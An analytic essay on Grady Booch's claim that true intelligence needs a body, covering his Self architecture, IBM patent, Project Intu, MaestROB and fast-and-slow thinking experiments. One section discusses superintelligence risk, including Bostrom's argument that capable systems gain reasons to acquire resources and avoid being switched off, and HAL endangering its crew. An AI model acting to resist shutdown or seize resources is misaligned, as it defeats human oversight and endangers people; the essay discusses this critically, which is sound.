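# Grady Booch on embodied cognition and what real intelligence requires

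## Booch's claim that true intelligence needs a body

Grady Booch is an American software engineer at IBM who holds that a machine needs a body before it can be truly intelligent. He became known for his methods for designing large programs and is a co-author of the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of diagrams for describing software. He became an IBM Fellow, the company's highest technical rank, when IBM bought his firm Rational Software in 2003. When eWEEK, a technology magazine, interviewed him in 2016, he was also chief scientist of Watson/M, an IBM Research project that put the company's Watson AI system into robots and other physical objects. He calls this work embodied cognition, and it was still his focus at IBM in February 2026, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter and podcast. Runciman, in *Grady Booch interview special*, wrongly introduces him as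 a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He gave the 2007 Turing Lecture of BCS, the British professional body for computing.

IBM's Watson beat two human champions on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, asked Booch, a software architect, to stand in at a lecture. Booch chose Watson's architecture as the topic, found that nobody had documented it, and spent several months with the team doing so. In a 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in Coconote's *Insights on Software Engineering Evolution*, he briefly describes Watson as a pipeline that combined a number of statistical programs and had no neural network. After documenting Watson, he led a year-long study of what IBM should do with the technology. He recalls telling management that there were things it could not do and that they should be careful about hyping it.

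In cognitive science, embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having and using a body. It developed in opposition to an older view that the mind is a program that manipulates symbols by rules, and that the brain just happens to be the machine that runs it. The two views differ on how someone catches a high ball. On the older view, she estimates the ball's speed and angle, calculates where it will land and runs there. But she can also reach the right spot without that calculation, by running so that the ball seems to climb at a steady rate. Researchers disagree about how far to take embodied cognition. A modest version holds that bodies shape what minds learn, while a strong version holds that bodily action is part of thinking itself, so nothing without a body could think.

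Booch started with a reasoning system that already existed. In *What is the Self?* (2017), the abstract for an online talk that SERC organised for 1 February 2017, he asks the audience to imagine Watson let loose in the physical world, with eyes, ears and touch to sense it and hands, feet and a face to act on it. He had used nearly the same words in an earlier talk, which eWEEK quoted alongside its interview at the time of IBM's World of Watson conference in Las Vegas. Helix Center's *Embodied AI* (2016) took his proposal as the premise for a public panel in October 2016, whose participants included the philosopher Ned Block and the robot maker David Hanson.

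The Helix Center's introduction to that panel credits research on the body with freeing AI from dualism, the idea that mind and body are separate. It then turns to Booch's proposal to give a working reasoning system eyes and hands. That proposal is rather close to dualism, because the mind comes first and the body is added later as equipment. Anyone who holds the strong version of embodied cognition should expect little from it, since Watson got its words from text, and adding a camera does not by itself connect those words to anything. Booch could reasonably reply that the system goes on learning once it is in the world, but his case would then depend on what it learns there, and the talks contain little about how that learning would work.

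His best-known illustration comes from the 2017 talk. A visitor who is late for a meeting on the 21st floor asks a stranger where the lift is, and the stranger silently nods towards it. Stevens Institute of Technology's *IBM Watson's Chief Scientist Shares Glimpse of the Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports the example together with Booch's statement that "embodiment is a requirement for true intelligence". The nod carries information only because the two people share a space and each can see which way the other is facing. The example therefore shows that some communication depends on bodies in a shared place. It gives much weaker support to the claim that true intelligence requires a body, because nobody would think a receptionist less intelligent for giving the same directions by telephone, where she cannot nod.

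In their patent application *Embodied Cognition Platform*, filed in March 2017, Booch and his IBM colleague Raphael Chancey described more exactly what existing systems lack (Booch and Chancey, 2018). They describe Siri, Alexa and Cortana as largely request-and-respond systems, which answer the user and do nothing else. They want a system with three further properties.

- Agency, which means acting without an explicit request. One of their examples is an assistant in the home of an elderly person, which could prompt her to get some exercise though nobody had told it to.

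- Reasoning and learning that change later behaviour. The same assistant would learn her habits and attend to departures from them, so a late breakfast might worry it in one household and mean nothing in another. Their word for this is "non-holonomic", a term from mechanics for systems whose present state depends on the path they took to reach it.

- Embodiment, which means that the system is "in and of the world" and that people meet it as a distinct "other". It has an identity, and it has a theory of mind, a representation of what it and the people around it know, want and feel.

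Agency and learning do not obviously need a body. A program that watches a company's accounts could raise an alarm without being asked and get better at it with experience. Booch's case for the body therefore rests almost entirely on embodiment, by which he means being present somewhere, having a self, and understanding other selves. In the 2017 talk he called the part about identity a little controversial, and said that systems with emotions and personalities of their own start to look "creepily like us".

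### What counts as a body

Booch's idea of a body includes more than robots. Booch and Chancey list a robot, an avatar, a space and an object as forms the system can take, and his usual examples of spaces were operating rooms, conference rooms and spacecraft. He conceded to eWEEK that avatars and spaces "require a little bit more thinking" than devices do. The avatars he had in mind came from Soul Machines, a company that grew out of the University of Auckland. Its engineers modeled the muscles of the human face, put a neural network behind the model and laid a photo-realistic skin on top.

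Booch counts a face on a screen as a body, though it cannot lift anything, because he wants Watson to act by "influence" as well as by force. A worried look can make a person stop what she is doing about as effectively as a hand on her arm. This explains why he includes the avatar, but it stretches the idea of a body a long way. The patent application's examples of actuators, the parts through which the system acts, include text, speech and displays as well as movement and force, and its examples of sensor input also include text. Taken literally, a chat program that reads and prints typed words has both sensors and actuators. Booch (2010) had used "body" even more loosely in an IBM research report, *On the Ontological Nature of Software-Intensive Systems*, where he called software without hardware "a spirit in search of a body". In that sense, any computer would count as a body.

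The most charitable reading is probably that Booch uses "body" to mean a lasting connection to one particular place. The system senses what happens there, can change it, and models itself as part of that place. A conference room that recognises and greets the people who walk in would have a body in this sense, but a question-answering service in a distant data centre that treats every query alike would not. This reading makes the claim easier to believe but less striking, because it leaves out much of what cognitive scientists find important about bodies. A room cannot stumble or get tired, and it has no hands to learn to use. If a room counts, evidence about how infants learn by grasping and crawling gives Booch's thesis little support.

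The term "true intelligence" also needs careful reading. In his 2016 TED talk, Booch said he had no interest in building a sentient machine and only wanted "a simple brain", something that "offers the illusion of intelligence". He had used similar language before. *I Think, Therefore I Am* (2013), the Computer History Museum's announcement of one of his lectures, refers to creating "the illusion of sentience". An illusion of intelligence is much easier to create than true intelligence, and a face and a voice plainly help, since people readily attribute a mind to anything that looks back at them. Booch's talks shift between these two aims, and the evidence that a body helps is far better for the illusion than for true intelligence.

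### The three ideas behind the design

Booch called his design Self. He dates it to an afternoon around 2014, when he and his colleagues were thinking about robots for a mission to Mars. In *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports Booch telling him that Self combines Marvin Minsky's society of mind, Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture and Douglas Hofstadter's strange loops.

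Minsky's theory holds that a mind consists of a great many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. (An agent here is a small process with one narrow job, unlike today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools.) His standard example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent for adding a block calls on one agent to find a block, another to grasp it and another to put it on top, and none of them represents the tower. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, similarly attributes the brain's functions to thousands of specialised sub-systems produced by a long evolution. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, Minsky argued for building systems from diverse components, some of them neural networks and some symbolic, and Booch describes Self as such a mixture.

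The theory also suited him because he had spent his career persuading programmers to build software out of objects, small units that each hold their own data and behaviour, and Minsky's agents look a lot like these. A passage from Booch's textbook on object-oriented design, which the quotation page *Grady Booch* reproduces, already cites Minsky's idea of the mind as a society of "otherwise mindless agents".

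Subsumption comes from robotics. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the design of ordinary computers had pushed AI towards a particular model of thought, and that intelligence in living things works completely differently. In his robots, each layer of behaviour links sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer might steer away from obstacles, the next might wander about, and a third might override the wandering to head for distant places. If the upper layers fail, the robot still avoids obstacles. The nearest equivalent in the patent application is a reflex. Booch and Chancey give the example of putting a pin in a hole, where the system wiggles the pin in response to its sensors, much as a person does, with hardly any thought about direction or distance.

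Booch borrowed Brooks's fast, layered control but not the argument that went with it. Brooks wanted to show how much a robot could do without a central model of the world, since it could sense the world directly. Booch's system does keep models of its surroundings, of other beings and of itself.

A strange loop is Hofstadter's term for a system that comes to represent itself, and he thinks such loops are the basis of the "I". M. C. Escher's print of two hands drawing each other illustrates the idea. A more ordinary example is a speaker who notices that her voice is shaking and becomes more nervous, so that her awareness of the shaking makes it worse. Microsoft's *Two Artificial Intelligence Legends Publish Sequels* (2007) covered the publication of *I Am a Strange Loop*, in which Hofstadter returned to the theme long after *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

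In Booch's design, the loop takes the form of a model the system has of itself. The model covers the system's sensors, skills and plans, and is meant to let it know what it does not know. A robot with such a model could decline to lift a box because it has no arm. This is useful, but a self-model can be a strange loop only if it feeds back into the behaviour it describes and changes along with it. Booch had something like this in mind by 2010, when he wrote of "meta agents" that observe a software system from within and so allow it to change and evolve. Hofstadter conjectures that such a loop would amount to an "I", but building one into a robot would not show whether he is right.

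None of the three ideas comes from a neuroscience laboratory. "I am not a neuroscientist," Booch wrote in the 2010 report, adding that his only qualifications were a brain, a mind and an "I". In the report, he warned about the habit of comparing brains to computers. He suggested that studying a brain through the few signals we can measure is like trying to understand the New York Stock Exchange from the electrical traces of a few instruments scattered around the globe, which would teach us something but not much about economics.

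He was less careful with the arithmetic at the end of the same report, where he compares an IBM Power7 chip with the brain. He gives the chip's speed as 264 gigaflops, and then as about 10^30 operations a second, far above an estimate of 10^13 to 10^16 for the brain. But 264 gigaflops is about 2.6 × 10^11 operations a second, which makes the brain at least 38 times faster than the chip. The error matters a little because he goes on to ask why computing is still so far from sentient life if machines already have the speed and the storage, and by this measure a single chip in 2010 did not have the speed.

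Booch told Marcus that he thinks the mind is computable, so his demand for a body is a claim about good design rather than about what computers can do in principle. By the time of the 2024 interview, he had spent about six years working with neuroscientists on the brain's architecture, including cortical columns, the small repeating units of the brain's outer layer. He began studying the brain seriously well after he had designed Self, so that work cannot be the basis for Self's design.

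### Teaching a machine its values

Booch also used the Mars mission to frame his TED talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, his most widely seen statement on AI. He argued that because radio signals take 13 minutes on average to travel from Earth to Mars, a crew in trouble cannot wait for Houston, so mission control has to travel inside the spacecraft. He said he needed to design something very like HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but without the homicidal tendencies. He thought most of the necessary abilities were already within reach, such as conversing, recognising emotions, and setting goals and carrying out plans. He described theory of mind as something "we are learning to do" and an ethical foundation as something "we must learn how to do".

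Booch thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom is fundamentally wrong to argue, in his book *Superintelligence*, that a machine far more capable than people could threaten all of humanity. Booch's main reason is how such machines are made: "We don't program them. We teach them." To teach a system to recognise flowers, he shows it thousands of flowers of the kinds he likes. To teach it Go, he has it play thousands of games, which also teaches it to tell a good game from a bad one. A legal assistant would learn a body of law along with the sense of mercy and justice it contains. Teaching therefore passes on values, and he would trust the result as much as a well-trained human, if not more.

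The flower example does not support so strong a conclusion. The training it describes gives a system a standard for correct answers, which engineers call ground truth. A system can meet that standard perfectly without caring about it, as a law student can write a fine essay on mercy without being merciful. Bostrom worries about a machine that understands human values very well and pursues something else. Booch summarizes Bostrom's argument as the claim that an insatiable thirst for information leads machines to learn how to learn and to discover goals contrary to human needs. This summary omits the argument's central step, that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off.

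Booch also argued that people would see the danger coming, because training such a system takes resources far beyond those of a lone individual. A superintelligence would also have to compete with human economies for resources. He added that "super knowing is very different than super doing". HAL endangered its crew only because it controlled the whole ship, and nobody is building an AI that runs the whole world. And in the end, he joked, "we can always unplug them". The distinction between knowing and doing is the strongest of these arguments, but his own research weakens it the most. He defines embodied cognition as giving a system that knows things the means to act on them and the agency to do so without being asked. His mission control for Mars would run a ship, as HAL did, too far away for anyone on Earth to intervene in time.

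Booch also said in the February 2017 webinar that a system that learns is hard to understand, debug and change, which Stevens Institute of Technology quotes him as calling "a pretty gnarly problem". An engineer can read the instructions that produced a mistake in an ordinary program. With a taught system she has the examples and the behaviour, but she cannot easily find out what the system learned from the examples. This makes it hard to check what a machine has learned about flowers, and also about values such as mercy. The trust Booch expressed in the TED talk depends on being able to check. A design made of many small agents helps somewhat, because an engineer can test each one against its own narrow job. But Booch and Chancey expect hundreds or thousands of agents in one system, many of them active at once, and Booch had written in 2010 that this kind of concurrency brings tremendous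 complexity of its own.

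## How the architecture works

The US patent office granted Booch and Chancey's application as patent 11,074,510 in July 2021, more than four years after the filing. The patent, *Embodied cognition platform for use in and control of a device* (Booch and Chancey, 2021), is the fullest technical account of the design. It divides the system into four main subsystems, which handle sensing, modelling, deciding and acting. The patent is good evidence of what Booch intended but not of how well the system would work, because IBM did not have to build the system or show that it performed well to get the patent, and much of the text lists things that a component "may" do.

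### The four subsystems

Signals enter through the sensor subsystem. It contains cameras, microphones and other sensors, as well as classifiers, programs that identify what a signal contains, such as a face, a sentence or the sound of breaking glass. A perception agent receives the signal, chooses a suitable classifier and combines the result with other information. If the signal seems to show a face, for example, the agent uses face recognition to identify the person. Each perception agent has a narrow job, such as handling all the sensors that detect movement. The subsystem turns raw sound and images into descriptions, such as "a person is standing at the door".

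The model subsystem receives these descriptions and combines them with what it already holds. It has three kinds of model.

- The model of the world covers the surroundings and the system's line of work. A shop robot would have a map showing doors, lifts and stairs, and an elder-care assistant would have information about medicines and care routines. Rules, constraints and values also belong here.

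- The model of others covers each person or machine the system deals with. It includes a theory of mind (the other's identity, goals, intentions, values and emotional state) along with recordings of past conversations and biometric data. If a shop had one robot to greet customers and another to help them, each would model the other.

- The model of itself lists the system's own sensors, actuators, skills, plans, reflexes and models. It takes much the same form as the model of another being, so it includes a theory of mind too.

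Insight agents reason over these models and produce conclusions. For instance, one could combine a recognised face with a stored job title and conclude that the head of the company has just arrived.

The self-model can reveal a missing ability, but it is much less useful for finding mistaken beliefs. If the robot mistakes one visitor for another, the error is stored in the model of others and looks like any other fact there. Booch and Chancey give no method for finding such errors. But one of the design principles in *self concepts*, the documentation for a later version of Self, is to assume that the system's knowledge of the world and of its own inner state is incomplete, contradictory and "often wrong".

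The agency subsystem decides what to do. A person or another machine can give it goals, or one of its own agents can generate them, which lets the system act without a request. Its agents turn the goals into plans, which lead to instructions for the actuators.

The actuator subsystem turns instructions into effects on the world, such as speech, movement, heat or an image on a screen. Its agents filter and combine the signals that control the actuators, and they apply safety rules. An actuator agent can block a force that would be dangerous in the current situation, so a robot could grip a metal part hard but not a patient's wrist.

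Two more subsystems support these four. The infrastructure subsystem holds the software that all the others share, such as the basic definition of an agent. Platform management handles security and moves components between the device and the cloud, so a robot can download a new skill when it needs one and upload what it has learned. The agents, blackboards and subsystems form a fixed core, but developers can swap the sensors, skills and models to suit the job.

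### Three shared blackboards

The agents exchange information by posting what they find to shared stores called blackboards. The idea is much older than Booch's work. In *Blackboard Systems* (1991), Corkill traces it to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program built nearly twenty years earlier. He compares a blackboard system to a group of specialists sitting around a real blackboard. Each watches for something she can use and adds her own contribution, which gives the others more to work with. None needs to know what the others know, or even that they exist.

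Booch and Chancey use three blackboards and limit who may post to each.

| Blackboard | Who may post | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Perception agents | What the system senses now and has sensed recently |
| Model | Insight agents | What the system knows about its present situation |
| Agency | Agents of the agency subsystem | What the system is doing |

An agent in any subsystem may subscribe to any blackboard and then receives a notice when another agent posts or changes an object there. An agent that greets visitors therefore needs no connection to the camera, and an engineer could replace the camera with a badge reader without changing the greeting agent. Because only perception agents may post to the perception blackboard, an engineer who finds a false entry there can limit the search to those agents.

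The arrangement works only if the agents can interpret one another's entries. Corkill points out that if a few modules share a private jargon, other modules can't use the information, while a format that every module understands may be less expressive. Booch and Chancey leave this choice open and allow an object on a blackboard to hold any information an agent has, but the programmers who wrote IBM's released code had to choose. Pell (2017) told a forum about the release in *Intu is opened sourced by IBM*, and the programmer Linas Vepstas replied that the code fixed the types of object in advance, with categories such as person, gesture and image. He wanted a system that could learn for itself what a person or a gesture is.

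### From goals to reflexes

Booch and Chancey describe behaviour at four levels. A goal is a desired outcome. A plan is a sequence of skills meant to achieve it. A skill is a single observable behaviour, such as picking something up, and may invoke reflexes. A reflex connects sensors and actuators in a closed loop, so each movement changes what the sensors detect, which changes the next movement.

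Booch and Chancey give the example of wiggling a pin into a hole. The system uses its sensors to check how close the pin is, shifts it a little, and checks again until the pin goes in. This loop has to run fast, and posting every reading to a blackboard and waiting for a planner to respond would slow it down, so they allow reflexes direct access to sensors and actuators.

The patent does not address whether this shortcut is safe. The actuator agents enforce the rule against dangerous force, so if a reflex can drive an actuator directly, it might bypass the agent that would have stopped it. A robot pushing a pin into a hole needs a limit on force. An engineer could build that limit into each reflex or into the motor itself, but the patent describes neither arrangement.

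Higher levels can also adjust lower ones. Plans can encourage or inhibit skills, and skills can do the same to reflexes. For example, a plan for checking on a sleeping patient could inhibit the skill of speaking while leaving the robot free to move. Booch and Chancey do not say whether inhibition blocks a behaviour or only makes it less likely.

An agent with a goal can create a new plan, take one from a catalogue or reuse one that the system has followed before. The catalogue may include plans from other machines of the same kind, and the patent's claims cover copying skills from a parent system to its "child instances" and adapting a skill to a particular device. This is an advantage over human learning, since a factory would need to teach only one robot. But it is in slight tension with the emphasis on embodiment, because a skill that moves easily from one body to another cannot depend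 much on the details of either.

Booch and Chancey do not mention Minsky, Brooks or Hofstadter in the patent, so linking its parts to those three thinkers' ideas is a matter of interpretation. Two of the links are well supported. *MaestROB* (Munawar, De Magistris et al., 2018), a paper on robot control that Booch co-wrote, traces Self's many concurrent agents and their blackboards to Minsky, and its hierarchy of reflexes, skills and goals to Brooks. The patent has the same parts under the same names.

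The architecture is less like Brooks's than it looks, though. The lower layers of his robots do not depend on the upper ones. In the patent, skills invoke the reflexes to carry out a plan, so the structure is closer to a chain of command. If the planning agents failed, there might be nothing left to set off the reflexes.

The link to Hofstadter is the weakest. *self concepts* applies his idea of a strange loop to the software's building blocks, although the self-model seems a more natural place to look for one. Everything in that version of Self is a "Concept", including the definition of a Concept, and the developers expect this self-reference to let the system reason about itself and act on the result. Such self-reference is fairly ordinary in programming languages and falls far short of an "I".

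### Opening a conference room door

Booch and Chancey's main worked example is a robot or concierge system that guards a conference room. It has to greet people and let in those allowed to enter.

1. An access agent subscribes to the perception blackboard, so that it will receive a notice when someone arrives.

2. The camera detects a visitor. A greeting agent subscribes to the agency blackboard.

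3. A perception agent classifies the visitor as human and posts this to the model blackboard. The system then identifies her from the model of others.

4. The perception agent posts her to the perception blackboard. A second perception agent uses the camera to read her emotional state, and the system attaches this as a tag.

5. The access agent receives the entry and posts a goal, greeting the visitor, to the agency blackboard.

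6. The greeting agent picks up the goal and creates a plan, using a template from the model of the world and the current context from the model and perception blackboards.

7. The system works out her access rights from the model of the world.

8. A conversation agent greets her in a way that suits her mood and her title. A visitor in a hurry gets a different greeting from one who seems relaxed.

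9. If she has the right to enter, the actuators open the door. The greeting agent then posts that it has completed its goal.

A card reader could do the seventh and ninth steps more cheaply. The rest of the machinery mainly lets the greeting depend on who the visitor is and how she feels, the sort of social skill Booch had in mind when he asked for a system that understands other selves. The example shows how information would reach the agent that needs it, but not that a camera can read a visitor's mood reliably. No later step would check for a mistake in that reading.

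The third step seems to break the patent's posting rule. Only agents belonging to a blackboard may post to it, and the model blackboard's agents are insight agents, but in this step a perception agent posts to it. The example has no insight agents, since its model subsystem consists of a blackboard and two models. Booch and Chancey also have the blackboard identify the visitor, though elsewhere in the patent a blackboard only stores entries and sends notices.

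The main claim in the 2018 application had no blackboard, but the granted version requires a model blackboard and an insight agent that posts its conclusions there. This makes the blackboard's omission from the worked example odder.

This is probably a drafting slip rather than a design flaw, because it is easy to fix. The perception agent could post the visitor to the perception blackboard. An insight agent subscribed to it could then look her up and post her name to the model blackboard, where the other agents could read it. Every step would then follow the rules. Still, the slip suggests that nobody checked the example closely against the architecture. The example also stops before the lowest levels of behaviour. No named skill, reflex or actuator agent takes part in opening the door, so the example doesn't show whether a reflex can bypass the limit on force.

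### When two goals conflict

The conference-room robot has one visitor and one goal. Booch and Chancey's second example, which they describe only briefly, is a robot that finds a meeting in someone's calendar and takes that person there. Suppose the same robot has both jobs, and a new visitor reaches the door just as somebody else asks for an escort. Two agents can work at the same time, each making a good plan for its own goal, but the robot cannot carry out both plans at once because it cannot guard the door while walking to the lift.

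The patent describes no way to choose between competing goals. Plans can inhibit skills at the level below, but this does not resolve conflicts between plans. The actuator agents combine signals, which could make such conflicts worse. If a robot averaged a command to turn left with a command to turn right, it would go straight ahead.

Corkill considers a separate control component essential to a true blackboard system. He compares it to a manager who decides which specialist may approach the blackboard next. Having the specialists share a single piece of chalk would also impose an order, he notes, but it would favour the fastest specialist over the most suitable one. In the software, each module that has something to add sends a quick estimate of how useful its contribution would be and what resources it would need, and the control component chooses among them. Booch and Chancey's system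 has blackboards but no such control component, so it would not meet his standard.

Later work on Self fills only part of this gap. Munawar and colleagues describe a plan manager that finds the most suitable plan for a goal, but it needs to have the goal first. In *self concepts*, "encourages" and "inhibits" can connect any two Concepts, and the connection can have a weight. A developer could therefore record that guarding the door inhibits leaving it, and how strongly, but someone still has to decide these priorities.

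Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, offer a more definite procedure. Their system also has models of the world, of others and of itself, and they cite an earlier paper that Booch wrote with several of them. A fast solver answers each problem from past experience and gives a confidence level. A metacognitive agent, which monitors and controls the system's reasoning, accepts this answer if there is too little time or memory for anything more, or if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake. Otherwise, the agent compares the quick answer with what a slower, more careful solver would be likely to achieve. If the quick answer has an expected reward of 6 and the slow solver an expected reward of 9, the agent runs the slow solver only if the penalty for using it is less than 3.

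This procedure sets how much effort to spend on one problem. It could help Booch's system detect when a reflex is no longer enough and the robot needs a new plan. To choose between the door and the escort, the robot would also need a common scale for comparing the two jobs, which neither design provides. This gap matters because Munawar and colleagues call connecting and orchestrating small services the key to a truly intelligent system.

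### How the system would learn

Learning is one of the three properties that Booch and Chancey say existing assistants lack, but they write little about how it would happen. Skills and reflexes may be scripted, taught or learned. Engineers would train the machine-learning models beforehand, and a model might keep learning in a particular robot. When a plan succeeds or fails, the system may store the result with the plan. The patent also covers a reflex subsystem that turns higher-level behaviour into a reflex, much as a person with enough practice stops thinking about each step. Booch and Chancey give no rule for when this should happen or test of whether the new reflex is safe.

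The closest thing the architecture has to a learning mechanism is storing successes and failures with a plan. This leaves out the hardest part, which is working out which of the system's many agents caused a failure. If a greeting goes badly, the robot may have misheard the visitor, misread her mood, mistaken her for someone else or chosen the wrong words. If the system records only that the plan failed, it may drop a good plan when the camera was at fault. It needs to identify the cause to improve, and spreading every action across so many agents makes this harder.

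Patents often leave such details open so that they cover many ways of building the same thing. *MaestROB* is more specific about skills, which can be fixed lists of movements, sets of if-then rules or trained models that learn from labelled examples or from trial and error. If a skill fails, the planner can make a new plan from the current state, and a person may have to step in if it cannot find one. These methods are workable for teaching a robot to insert a part, but they give little guidance on how an elder-care assistant would learn one household's habits without instruction.

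The patent's main claim does not require learning, so a device whose every skill was scripted by a programmer could satisfy it. Booch set a much higher standard in public. Stevens Institute of Technology's report on his 2017 webinar contrasts assistants such as Siri, which follow a programming model, with embodied systems that learn instead of being programmed. The difference also affects his argument about safety. In the TED talk, he trusted machines to pick up human values as people taught them. The patent lists values beside rules and constraints in the model of the world, but does not describe how they would get there or what would happen when two of them conflict.

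## What was built and what the tests showed

### Project Intu

In November 2016, four months before Booch and Chancey filed their patent application, IBM released an experimental version of Project Intu, software for putting Watson into robots, avatars and other devices. The company launched it at a developer conference in San Francisco, as Taft reported in *IBM Launches Project Intu for Embodied Cognition* (2016). Intu linked a device's sensors and moving parts to Watson's online services for conversation, language and image recognition. A developer who wanted a robot to greet hotel guests normally had to program each movement separately. With Intu, she could combine movements that suited the job, according to the news site IT-Online.

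Intu ran on Windows, Mac and Linux computers, on the Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) and on the humanoid robots Pepper and Nao. In its installation guide, IBM lists smell, sonar and vibration among the senses Intu could support, and scent emitters among its outputs. According to *Intu*, another guide to the code, the basic version needed only three services, which turn speech into text, conduct a conversation and turn text into speech. The instructions for the Raspberry Pi call for a microphone and a speaker but no camera. A device like that is close to the Siri-style assistants that Booch and Chancey wanted to go beyond.

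IBM released the code as open source in July 2017 under the name Self. The code implements at least part of the patented design. Munawar and colleagues, who include Booch, write that Intu is built on the Self architecture, and they describe how it handles a spoken question. One component turns the speech into text, and a classifier identifies the text as a question. A question agent finds a response and creates the goal of answering. A plan manager then chooses a plan for that goal, and the robot speaks. These steps follow the patent's sequence from perception to goal to plan to skill. The example does not use a model of the self or of other people, though these models matter most to Booch's case for a body.

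It is unclear how much of the programming Booch did. Rob High, Watson's chief technology officer, spoke for IBM at the launch, and neither the news reports nor the installation guides mention Booch. It is also unclear whether anyone still maintains the code. The guides recommend Python 2.7, which lost official support in 2020, so Intu would probably need repairs before it could run now.

Pell announced the release on the forum of OpenCog, a rival project to build a thinking machine, where it got a harsh reception. Ben Goertzel, OpenCog's best-known researcher, wrote that someone seemed to have drawn a UML diagram of the human mind, made a software object for each part and filled the objects with hard-coded rules. Booch helped create UML. Linas Vepstas counted four or five kinds of sensor in the release and guessed that ROS, the standard open-source software for robots, had hundreds.

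Vepstas admitted to only a quick skim, and he may have been wrong that the system could not save its knowledge to disk. The guide to High's copy of the code describes a database file that does this. Goertzel's objection is more serious. Calling a component a model or an agent does not give it any ability to learn, and the patent contains little about learning either.

### Two robots and a missing peg

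In 2018 Munawar and six colleagues at IBM's Tokyo laboratory, together with Booch, used Intu as the core of MaestROB, a framework for teaching robots by speech and demonstration. MaestROB has plans and skills much like those in the patent. The level below them consists of gestures, direct commands to a particular robot, such as moving an arm to certain coordinates.

The demonstration used two robots. Pepper can see, talk and move around, but it has no powerful gripper. The UR5, an industrial arm, can repeat a movement to within 0.1 millimetres, but it has no camera. A person tells Pepper that he is going to teach it a peg assembly task, then puts the pegs into their holes while it watches. Pepper records the scene at the start and the end, works out which objects have gone where, and shows a plan on its screen for approval. It then goes to the arm and sends it a sequence of instructions,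 and the arm inserts the pegs. When the plan fails on a later run, Pepper comes back, compares the scene with the one it recorded earlier, finds that a peg is missing and asks for help.

The planner combines what the camera detects with stored facts about objects. If the scene contains two pegs and one round hole, for example, image recognition supplies the shapes and sizes. The planner then uses a stored rule about what fits into what to reject the wrong peg before the arm moves.

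This was a demonstration, not a test. Munawar and colleagues report no success rate, number of trials or comparison with another system. They also simplified the task considerably. Pepper located the objects by barcodes and moved between fixed positions, and the programmers had specified in advance that the task would be insertion.

The way the arm finds the hole does bear on the value of a body. The arm learned by trial and error to find the direction of the hole with a force sensor, and it is hard to see how a system could pick up that skill from text. But Pepper, which has a quite different body, made the plan from only a list of the arm's skills. So some skills may well depend on a body even if planning how to use them does not.

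### The proposal to combine fast and slow thinking

By 2020 Booch was also working on how a machine should divide its effort between quick and careful thinking. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between two kinds of thought. System 1 is quick and intuitive and, according to the paper, handles about 95% of our decisions. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it for things like long calculations. Practice can move a task from System 2 to System 1, as when a child learns to read.

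Booch and his ten co-authors loosely compare machine learning to System 1, because it builds quick and sometimes biased judgments from experience, and logic, search and planning programs to System 2. They propose combining the two in one machine that uses a form of introspection to choose between them. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since human intuition includes common sense and a basic grasp of cause and effect, which they thought machine learning lacked.

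Most of the paper consists of ten groups of research questions, none of which concerns a body. Several concern the switch between the two kinds of thinking, such as what should trigger it and when a problem should go back to the fast solver. Another question is whether a machine needs to take hard problems one at a time, as people do, or could work on several at once. Measurement is also a problem, because researchers usually judge machine learning by how often it is right and logic by whether its conclusions are correct. For the architecture, the authors favour many simple components that act independently, and they cite Minsky and Brooks, so the proposal continues the thinking behind Self.

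The paper reports no experiments. Several of Booch's co-authors later ran experiments with other researchers on a system called SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". Booch is not an author of any of the experimental papers, although the first thanks him as a member of the project team.

All of the experiments ran in software, on grids, planning puzzles and programming problems. They can show whether two solvers work better together than apart, but not that intelligence needs a body, because that would require comparing the same system with and without one.

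### Crossing a grid

In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) had the system cross a nine-by-nine grid. Each move loses 4 points, and reaching the goal earns 10. Breaking a constraint, for instance by entering a penalised cell or moving in a penalised direction, loses 50. Each move has a one-in-ten chance of going astray at random.

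The fast solver picks the move with the best record in that cell. The slow solver uses a model of human choice from psychology. It scores each move for speed and for safety, attends to one of these at a time, and adds up each move's advantage over the alternatives. Suppose a shortcut scores 9 for speed and 2 for safety, while a detour scores 5 and 8. The shortcut gains 4 points on the detour each time attention is on speed and loses 6 each time it is on safety, so the detour wins if attention is evenly divided. The full model also lets earlier totals fade and similar options inhibit each other. The scores come from earlier training on the same grid, so the slow solver starts with a good deal of knowledge.

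At each move, a metacognitive module chooses between the two solvers. Over 1,000 journeys on each of ten grids, the system relied mostly on the slow solver at first and used the fast one more often after about 450 journeys. The fast solver improved because it could draw on the slow solver's recorded moves. When it worked alone, with only its own record to learn from, it continued to perform poorly. Combining the solvers therefore helped, and the improvement looks somewhat like a person acquiring a skill.

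The claim that the system's routes are "human-like" is much weaker. Instead of testing people, Ganapini and colleagues treated the slow solver's routes as the human standard and found that the combined system's routes resembled them more than the fast solver's did. Since the combined system contains the slow solver and often uses its moves, some resemblance was guaranteed.

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, ran a fuller version, with 500 journeys on each of ten grids. They added a reflection stage, in which the system replays some past journeys with the slow solver alone and adjusts how readily it will call that solver in future. These are the averages when the fast solver always picks the move with the best record:

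| | Fast solver alone | Slow solver alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (higher is better) | −622 | −208 | −156 |
| Number of moves | 21.6 | 11.5 | 16.3 |
| Computing time (milliseconds) | 26 | 236 | 100 |

The combined system has the best score, but the slow solver finds shorter routes and the fast solver takes less time. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figures but says the combination is better on all three measures.

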